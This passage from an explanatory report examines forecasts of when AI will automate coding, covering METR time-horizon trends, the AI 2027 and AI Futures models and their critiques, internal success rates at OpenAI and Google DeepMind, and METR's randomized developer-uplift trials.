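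The two forecasters disagreed most about the required horizon. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough, while Lifland estimated ten years. Lifland's estimate was that high because it applied to tasks like METR's, timed with METR's contractors. For real work, timed with the best people, his estimate was six months. The 80% range around his ten-year estimate ran from one month to 1,200 years. That is almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months per doubling.

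The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the doubling time stays constant from March 2025, the trend reaches Jurkovic's threshold in December 2028 and Lifland's, which is eighty times higher, in April 2031. If each doubling instead takes 90% as long as the one before (d = 0.9), the dates are August 2027 and April 2028, and the gap between them shrinks from 28 months to eight.

The model's own dates were earlier because it assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland's median settings gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The assumed speed-up therefore made the date at least 15 months earlier in one case and two and a half years earlier in the other, but no trend comparable to METR's supported it.

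(Lifland and Jurkovic also built a second model, which began with AIs reaching top scores on RE-Bench and then added guesses for the remaining gaps, such as working without outside feedback. Its medians were 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.)

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a forum user called titotal published a long critique of these models. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) conceded several errors but defended the general approach.

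titotal found the most consequential error by running the model backwards to check whether it reproduced the past. The model implied that AI had made research in earlier years slower than it would have been without AI. This was due to a bug in how the model raised AI's effect on the speed of research, which was supposed to grow gradually from 1.1x at the start to 8.5x for a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code set the effect to 3.06x instead of the intended 1.87x.

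Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. After this and other corrections, some prompted by a second critic, Lifland's median from the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal also noticed that the starting horizon has no effect on when the horizon becomes infinite. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d = 0.9, that happens after 45 months, whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI is. If the horizon were two doublings lower, at just under 4 minutes, the first doubling would take 4.5 / 0.81, or 5.6 months, and the horizon would become infinite about 11 months later than before.

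That removes the absurdity, but the date still depends on d, which nobody has measured. Given the current doubling time, d alone determines when the horizon becomes infinite.

The critique also plotted several curves that fit METR's past data but led to quite different futures. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the data allowed this, and Moss later supported the point by finding that four trend shapes fit equally well. Lifland and Kokotajlo also admitted that a widely shared chart of the AI 2027 trajectory showed a simplified curve rather than a run of the model, and that the code behind the chart had its own bug.

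They disagreed that the model was too complicated for so few data points. They argued that if they left out a factor such as AI speeding up research, they would have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards. That is a fair reason to write the guesses down, but it doesn't make the resulting date more certain.

### Must the horizon become infinite?

titotal thought that the forecast gave too much weight to superexponential growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that it had given too little, for reasons that owe little to METR's data.

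Their main argument is that METR measures a task's length by the time it takes people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to reach infinity at some finite point. Exponential growth never does this, so the trend must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

The argument depends on what counts as beating people. An AI could be better than any person at very long tasks and still fail most of them, and its measured horizon would then be finite. Lifland and Kokotajlo think this less likely but don't rule it out. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that METR's human times leave out failed attempts, so a task that only one person in 10,000 can do counts as a one-hour task if that person takes an hour. An AI that succeeds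 at it 30% of the time does far better than people in general, but the result still counts as evidence that its 50% horizon is below an hour.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that growth becomes faster than exponential at some point. That point could come after the horizon reaches ten work-years, in which case the dates from the exponential trend would still be right for most purposes.

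A second argument is about when the bend begins. An AI mostly needs more specialized knowledge to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, but to go from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks, it mostly needs to get better at planning, breaking problems down and noticing mistakes. Those skills help with every part of every long task, so a small improvement in them should lengthen the horizon a lot.

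Lifland tried to quantify this intuition by estimating how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for d. He expected the effect to become substantial at time horizons between weeks and months. By his estimates, a constant d makes growth bend too early, but he found no better formula that was equally simple.

The theory predicts that as AIs get better at long tasks, their success rate will fall less steeply with task length, so METR's fitted curves should become flatter. Lifland told AXRP that this doesn't seem to be happening yet. When Filan suggested that someone with other intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027, Lifland said the problem was unavoidable for now.

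### What the AI Futures Model changed

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, still uses METR's trend, but it plots the horizon against effective compute instead of the calendar. Each doubling of the horizon needs d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before, where d is called the doubling difficulty growth factor. If d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. If d is below 1, it grows superexponentially, and if d is above 1, it grows more slowly than exponentially. As METR noted, changing d alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to about 2050.

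Lifland's median for d is 0.92, and he puts about 90% on superexponential growth, twice his earlier estimate. With his median settings, the new model gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder, almost five years later than the old model's January 2027, even though the higher probability of superexponential growth would by itself bring the date forward.

About two of those years come from modeling a smaller boost from AI before it can fully automate coding. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. The old model left this out, so if AI doubled the speed of software research, software kept improving twice as fast indefinitely. On AXRP, Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI that speeds up research a millionfold but achieves very little because algorithms are already close to their limits when it arrives.

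Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff accounts for roughly another year, and so does counting the compute that experiments use. The last year comes from new parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend. Most of the five years therefore relates to what drives progress, and fairly little to METR's measurements.

Kokotajlo's tests of the new model show that using a recent, faster doubling time can move the forecast almost as much as assuming superexponential growth. With his settings, the model put the Automated Coder in 2029. Making growth purely exponential moved that to 2034, but also using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. He wasn't sure that his other settings still made sense with exponential growth, particularly the required horizon. He has said he doesn't know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether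 it would have to be 100 years.

Both forecasters also adjusted the model's output using their own judgement. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. His 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085.

### Has the trend steepened?

If the recent pace is a lasting change, a forecaster should fit the trend to recent years. If it is a temporary boost, the long-run average is safer. If it is the start of a superexponential curve, both approaches underestimate future growth.

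Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and checked how well each predicted the next six months of releases, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test.

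Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so this looks more like a switch to a faster exponential than a curve that keeps bending. But on each measure some of the bending curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate precisely.

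The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. AI companies have been training models hard on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it practises. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. The lack of a clear speed-up on WeirdML may therefore suggest that the speed-up elsewhere is narrower than it looks, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

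Reinforcement learning also gives a reason to expect the pace to drop. While it used a small share of training compute, companies could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up most of that total. Kokotajlo expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average for this reason. He also doubted that the speed-up was the start of a superexponential curve, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and the argument about infinite horizons doesn't apply to them.

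*METR Time Horizons* likewise predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows little sign of one so far. Even if growth slowed, the gains already made would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven months, a difference that would take another two years to make up at the older pace. If the recent pace lasted for one year from spring 2026 and the doubling time then returned to seven months, a 16-hour horizon would reach a work-year in 37 months, in spring 2029.

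The speed-up may be smaller than it appears. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizons seemed to return to their earlier slope after o3. Another noticed that the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had drawn attention, was on a straight line with those of o3 and GPT-5.2. The 50% and 80% horizons had previously risen together, so noise may have inflated some of the recent 50% figures.

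### If compute growth slows

Another reason to expect slower progress is that companies may not be able to keep buying chips at the present rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect the trend.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and get harder to find as the easy ideas run out. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, then

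growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much running more experiments speeds up the improvement of algorithms, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon, and the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen.

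OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will slow from about 2028. If time-horizon growth slows accordingly, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. More demanding thresholds are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require come after the slowdown.

For the same reason, the delay depends on how fast horizons are growing now. Suppose compute growth halves in spring 2028, two years after the 16-hour measurement. If horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months, they will have almost reached a work-year by then, and the slowdown adds one month. If they have been doubling every seven months, only about half the needed doublings will have happened. The wait, counted from the measurement, then grows from 49 months to 73, which moves the date from spring 2030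 to mid-2032.

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms within each family. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, but less so after they corrected for the larger models having too little training data for their size.

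A constant γ means that every doubling of the time horizon needs the same proportional increase in effective compute, which corresponds to d = 1 in the AI Futures Model. If the levelling-off is real, d would be above 1, whereas Lifland expects it to be below 1. But two families of older models are weak evidence about horizons of months or years, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive.

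They also assume that a shortage of experiments, not researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out an explosion in which automated researchers improve AI without extra chips. The result is the same if human labour matters too but slows down along with compute. In the AI Futures Model, AI labour can speed up research and so offset some of a compute slowdown.

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, compute costs did not start growing faster at the same time. This counts against strict proportionality between horizon growth and compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues use an average over 2019 to 2025, which hides the change. Slower compute growth would very probably slow the horizon trend, but their exact delay estimates depend on the ratio between the two growth rates, which has already changed once.

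### A scale without equal units

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability, including those used in all these forecasts, has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. A measure without equal units can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so it makes little sense to ask whether capability is growing exponentially or speeding up.

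Lewis found in METR's data that a model's horizon roughly doubles with every 6 percentage points it gains on the task suite. Steady gains in score therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from 293 minutes to 719, would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

He suggests that the trend is exponential partly because the time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them. Someone who knows the multiplication tables may be a hundred times faster than a child who has to work out each answer, but few would call them a hundred times better at mathematics. On this view, exponential growth in horizons could reflect roughly steady growth in ability.

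Lewis also suggests that the 2024 speed-up could have happened without any change in the pace of AI progress. METR's shortest tasks are single small decisions, while its longer ones need many correct steps in a row. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Once models had mastered the shortest tasks, steady improvement would have produced faster gains in time horizon.

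Something similar may have happened to the ECI, because the benchmarks added since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks do. In that case, the two measures don't confirm each other. WeirdML, which separates models less sharply and shows no speed-up, is as consistent with this explanation as with Epoch AI's. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

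If he is right about 2024, the slope is slower for very short tasks and faster for longer ones. Every milestone in the table above concerns tasks that are longer still, so the recent doubling time would be the better one to extend, even though AI progress had not sped up. Forecasters would also have less reason to expect a return to seven months, and the shorter doubling time would no longer count as evidence for superexponential growth.

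Lewis's objection doesn't affect the ranking of models or forecasts made in METR's own units. The prediction that some model will have a 2,000-hour horizon by spring 2028 is true or false regardless of how much ability an hour of horizon represents. But if doublings are not equal steps in ability, the next seven may need less progress than the last seven, as Lifland expects, or more.

The objection applies most strongly to the required horizon. Lewis accepts extending a trend to a threshold, but points out that only the threshold then connects the measurement to anything people care about. Lifland and Jurkovic worked from the same measurements, but their thresholds differed by a factor of eighty.

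## Checking benchmark horizons against real work

Part of the disagreement over thresholds is about how METR's tasks compare with an ordinary job. Lifland's 2025 thresholds were ten years on tasks like METR's and six months on real work, which implied that a benchmark horizon is about twenty times as long as a horizon on real work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published success rates for AI on their internal work, which allow a rough estimate of the gap.

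### Why a benchmark horizon may not carry over

METR's tasks have fixed instructions and automatic scoring, and the model works alone. In workplaces, as Lee points out, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, it isn't always clear what needs doing, the goal can change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

Automatic scoring alone may account for much of the gap between benchmark results and real work. A program can check that code gives the right output, but a project's maintainers also care whether they can read the code and build on it. METR found in March 2026 that many AI-written changes that pass the tests would not satisfy maintainers. A summary in *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026) puts the share at half of the passing changes on SWE-bench. The maintainers objected to poor code quality and breaches of their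 projects' conventions.

Rejecting half of a model's successes can shorten its horizon by far more than half. The invented model from earlier has a two-hour horizon and passes 86% of 15-minute tasks. If maintainers reject half of its passing solutions at every task length, it produces usable code on 43% of the 15-minute tasks. The share of tasks with usable code stays below 50% even for the shortest tasks, so the model has no 50% horizon.

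That is too harsh, since maintainers probably accept more of the short changes, and a rejected change may need only a few minutes of repair. METR's contractors also had to satisfy only the scoring program, and would have taken longer to write code fit to merge. But the calculation shows that a horizon's level depends strongly on what counts as success.

The human times also make benchmark horizons look longer, because they come mostly from people new to the code. In METR's repository experiment, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

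### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded on tasks from the company's research staff. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a human, without timing anyone, and grouped the tasks by that estimate. It used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed much of the vaguest work. In November, OpenAI published newer figures using an updated method.

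Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Counting only unaided successes is a strict standard. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, so allowing help would have more than doubled the success rate on tasks of that length. The strict standard also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, because its definition of an intern included human direction.

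Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's November report, except the two for technical questions and environments, which come from a Russian news story about the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
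| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the spread may come from differences in task length. But the lower rows of the table matter most for the Automated Coder, because a company still needs its programmers as long as AI fails three-quarters of the time on some of the code they write.

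Because of this spread, changing the mix of tasks can also change the overall success rate, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers give agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks. At the rates in the table, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If researchers then notice what the agents are good at and give them monitoring tasks three-quarters of the time, the rate rises to 66%.

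OpenAI warned of this problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, so the rise may not be due only to improvement in the agents. Such a change could bias the figures in either direction. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each length band also became harder, the agents improved more than the figures suggest.

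Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can help estimate the gap between benchmarks and real work, but not a growth rate.

### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the familiar forecasting charts are badly wrong about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google DeepMind.

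He compares these figures with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has measured, a score five points higher on the ECI goes with roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model's ECI score can be used to estimate its horizon when no measurement exists. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-work figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its real-work figure.

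Naam also thinks the gap is widening. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would imply. He concludes that forecasters should now rely on data from real use.

His comparison with AI 2027 gives an even larger gap, of more than 100 times, but is harder to interpret. The AI 2027 chart used METR's scale, so it should be tested against METR's measurements. Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 expected real-world horizons to be shorter.

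### How much of the gap is real

Naam's main adjustment was to raise OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. This is reasonable, because for most of METR's tasks at least one person has shown that a solution exists.

Adjusting for impossible tasks matters a lot at 80% reliability. If one real task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 0.6, that cuts the measured 80% horizon by more than half, but the 50% horizon by less than a quarter. If one task in five is impossible, an agent has to complete all the others to reach 80%. Naam says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. However, he describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the 33 and the 41 may not be comparable.

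The benchmark horizons in this comparison are less reliable than they look because they are converted from ECI scores. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. Those ratios are probably too low because models improved between spring and October, but raising the first from 12 to 33 assumes that the five-point rule still holds for the newest models.

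Forecasters already expected some gap. Naam says METR estimated that an expert in a particular field could be as much as ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose work provided its human times. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1. Dividing instead by 18, the largest ratio from METR's repository experiment, leaves gaps of about 2, which is no bigger than the possible error in METR's human times.

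This explanation works only if OpenAI's time estimates are for someone who knows the project. If they are for a competent outsider, the agents and METR's models are measured against the same kind of person, and the whole gap must come from other causes, such as vague instructions, stricter standards or unreliable tools.

Errors in the estimated times would also shorten the 80% horizon. A task whose estimate is off by a factor of three ends up in the wrong length band. Each band then mixes easier and harder tasks, so success falls less steeply from one band to the next than it would with accurate estimates. In METR's formula, a flatter curve with the same 50% horizon has a shorter 80% horizon. METR's human times also contain errors, but most of those times come from people who did the tasks.

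Together, these effects could plausibly account for most of a 33-fold gap, even if AI progress has not slowed. The gap still matters for decisions about using AI now. Someone deciding whether to let an agent do an afternoon's work unsupervised should pay more attention to OpenAI's 46% than to METR's chart.

### The level and the growth rate

A constant ratio between benchmark and real horizons delays a forecast by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 35 months at the older figure of seven months. A forecaster who assumed that AI could do a month of real work once it reached a one-month horizon on METR's tasks should add that delay.

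Lifland had already allowed for a factor of about 20. Raising it to 33 adds less than one doubling, or under three months at the recent pace and about five at the older one. Naam's estimate of the level therefore comes fairly close to confirming one of the more speculative numbers in the AI 2027 forecast, although the two factors don't measure quite the same thing.

Slower growth on real work would be much more serious, because it would lengthen every remaining doubling. OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough check. Place each band's success rate at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month:

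| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October 80% horizon matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because he adjusted the success rates first. The difference between the growth rates at 50% and 80% reliability is more informative. Real-work horizons hardly grew at 80%, while at 50% they doubled in about five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest trend but faster than its long-run average.

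Both results come from the same four success rates. The agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve (β fell from 0.69 to 0.46) and kept the 80% horizon low. If their success rate on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and the doubling time about six months. The 80% horizon is a poor guide to the pace of progress here, because the higher success rate lowers it from 28 minutes to 16.

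Naam's finding of slow growth also concerns the 80% horizon, over an even shorter period. On METR's latest trend, the horizon would double only a little more than once in the four months from June to October. The slow growth could still be real, because agents may keep failing a fifth of 15-minute tasks due to problems that better models don't fix, such as broken tools or requests that nobody could interpret. Companies would then have to keep supervising agents even on small jobs, but progress on day-long tasks could still be fast.

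A simpler comparison doesn't need the curve. In October, agents succeeded on 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than they achieved in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at those success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months. This comparison still assumes that tasks of a given length stayed equally hard. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

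Benchmark progress at OpenAI was probably faster over a similar period. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024. At five points per doubling, OpenAI's rate corresponds to a horizon doubling time of 3.7 months, compared with five months on real tasks. This supports Naam's view that the gap is growing, but at 50% reliability it is growing slowly, by a factor of about 1.4 over seven months.

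The forecast date depends mostly on which of these growth rates is used. Suppose the milestone is a horizon of one work-month (167 hours) on real tasks. The October 50% horizon is 6.2 doublings short of that, so at five months per doubling the milestone would be reached in spring 2029. The October 80% horizon, 16 minutes, is 9.3 doublings short, so at 19 months per doubling the date would be 2041. If the 80% horizon instead doubled every 3.6 months, the date would be mid-2029. Almost all of the twelve-year difference therefore comes from the growth rate, which depends on a few percentage points in one length band.

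### Work that is hard to score

OpenAI's tasks are more realistic than METR's, but the need to measure success still favours tasks with a clear outcome. Some AI research work, such as deciding whether an experiment is worth running or whether an evaluation measures anything useful, has no clear outcome for months, if ever.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks of this kind. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

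The same report says that METR rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The new rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. The change suggests improvement, but two verbal ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

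OpenAI's researchers see similar weaknesses. According to the Russian report, they think people are still better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. TechRadar adds that AI work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

The human lead in ideas may be shrinking. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, staff credited people with the ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training a model. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. These are impressions, so we can't estimate a growth rate from them either.

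These weaknesses matter more for the Superhuman AI Researcher than for the Automated Coder, which by definition can leave the choice of experiments to people. But the Automated Coder does need to recognize good code. Poor judgment of code could also distort OpenAI's measurements, because an AI agent classified the outcomes. If the agent counted some flawed work as success, the real-work horizons are even shorter than they appear.

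## Measuring uplift with controlled trials

Uplift, or how much AI speeds people up, is hard to measure because someone who has just finished a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. To avoid relying on such guesses, researchers can run a randomized controlled trial, in which they take real tasks, decide at random which ones developers may use AI for, and compare the completion times.

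METR ran one such trial in early 2025 and began another that August. In the first, AI slowed experienced developers down. The second suggested a small speed-up, but METR considers that estimate too low.

### How the trials worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. Each developer listed issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, from a software project they already worked on. They split up any issue that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each issue, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. They did the work, sent it through the project's normal review, and recorded how long it took, including time spent on any fixes the reviewer asked for.

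The result is a percentage change in time, which converts to uplift:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

uplift = 1 / (1 + change in time)

If tasks take 20% less time when AI is allowed, uplift is 1/0.8, or 1.25x.

The coin flip applies to each task separately, so each developer works both with and without AI, and a few fast programmers can't skew the result by all landing in one group. The developers also define the tasks before the flip, which helps avoid a problem with earlier field experiments. Those experiments counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing.

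The trial measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. Developers could choose whether to use it, and in the screen recordings METR labelled, they did not use it on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

### The 2025 slowdown

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

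Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, an uplift of 0.84x. The gap in the raw averages was 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut it by 20%, equivalent to working at 1.25x speed. Their measured speed was 0.84x, so AI had slowed them down. Outside experts did worse, with machine learning researchers predicting a 38% cut and economists 39%. The developers were still reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

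Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects so well that it could help them little. The projects were large and complicated and depended on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. With so few tasks, none of these explanations is firmly established, but developers did slow down more on issues they knew better, which is consistent with the explanation that AI helps less when developers know their projects well.

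Most of these causes are specific to the setting, so the result is weak evidence about a beginner, a new project or a better model. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* tries to quantify how weak. The trial's confidence interval, 2% to 39% more time with AI, accounts for chance in which tasks went into which group, but not for how the result would differ with other developers, projects or tools. A single trial has no data on that variation, so the reanalysis uses the typical variation between trials in medicine and economics. It estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average. In one version, the 95% range for the average effect is from 55% less time to 193% more (2.2x to 0.34x uplift).

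Those ranges assume that trials of coding tools vary as much as trials of drugs, and nobody knows whether they do. But it is fair to complain that a trial of sixteen people can't settle how much AI helped programmers in general, even if the question is limited to the models of early 2025.

### The follow-up

The second trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026. The table shows them alongside the first trial's results.

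| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval | Uplift | Interval as uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| 10 returning in late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| 47 new in late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

The AI Futures Project interprets the follow-up as showing an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. The intervals for both groups of developers include zero effect. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI should help more, yet their estimate is lower. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the intervals overlap so much.

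Selection could also be the cause, and it is METR's main reason for thinking both estimates are too low. By late 2025, a growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so some turned the study down. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. The trial therefore lost many of the people who expected the most from AI.

METR found in surveys that 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part were leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

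A trial can greatly underestimate uplift if it leaves out a few tasks that AI speeds up a lot. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up at all, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so uplift is 1.9x. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the trial measures an uplift of 1x.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. Developers increasingly gave an agent one task and worked on another while they waited. Suppose two tasks would take two hours each by hand, and a developer with two agents finishes both in the same two hours. If she records two hours for each, the trial shows no uplift, even though she did four hours' work in two. Some developers told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

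There were smaller problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that the quality of their code, or how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

The size of the bias is much harder to estimate. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* started from an overall speed-up of 6% and tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. Even with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, the adjusted speed-up was only about 20%. But that adjustment can only extrapolate from the tasks that developers submitted, and they held back the 20-hour tasks.

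Developers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time, and they were wrong. If people refuse to work without AI because of the same kind of belief, their refusal is weak evidence of how much they gain. Still, it is hard to mistake a 20-hour task for a 2-hour one, and agents had improved a lot since early 2025. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this kind of trial as now unreliable.

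### Uplift on which tasks?

Paying developers enough to submit every task would fix the selection problem, but it would not settle which tasks to count. AI changes what people choose to do, and people will do more of a task that AI makes ten times faster. In May 2026, METR distinguished three quantities that are all called uplift.

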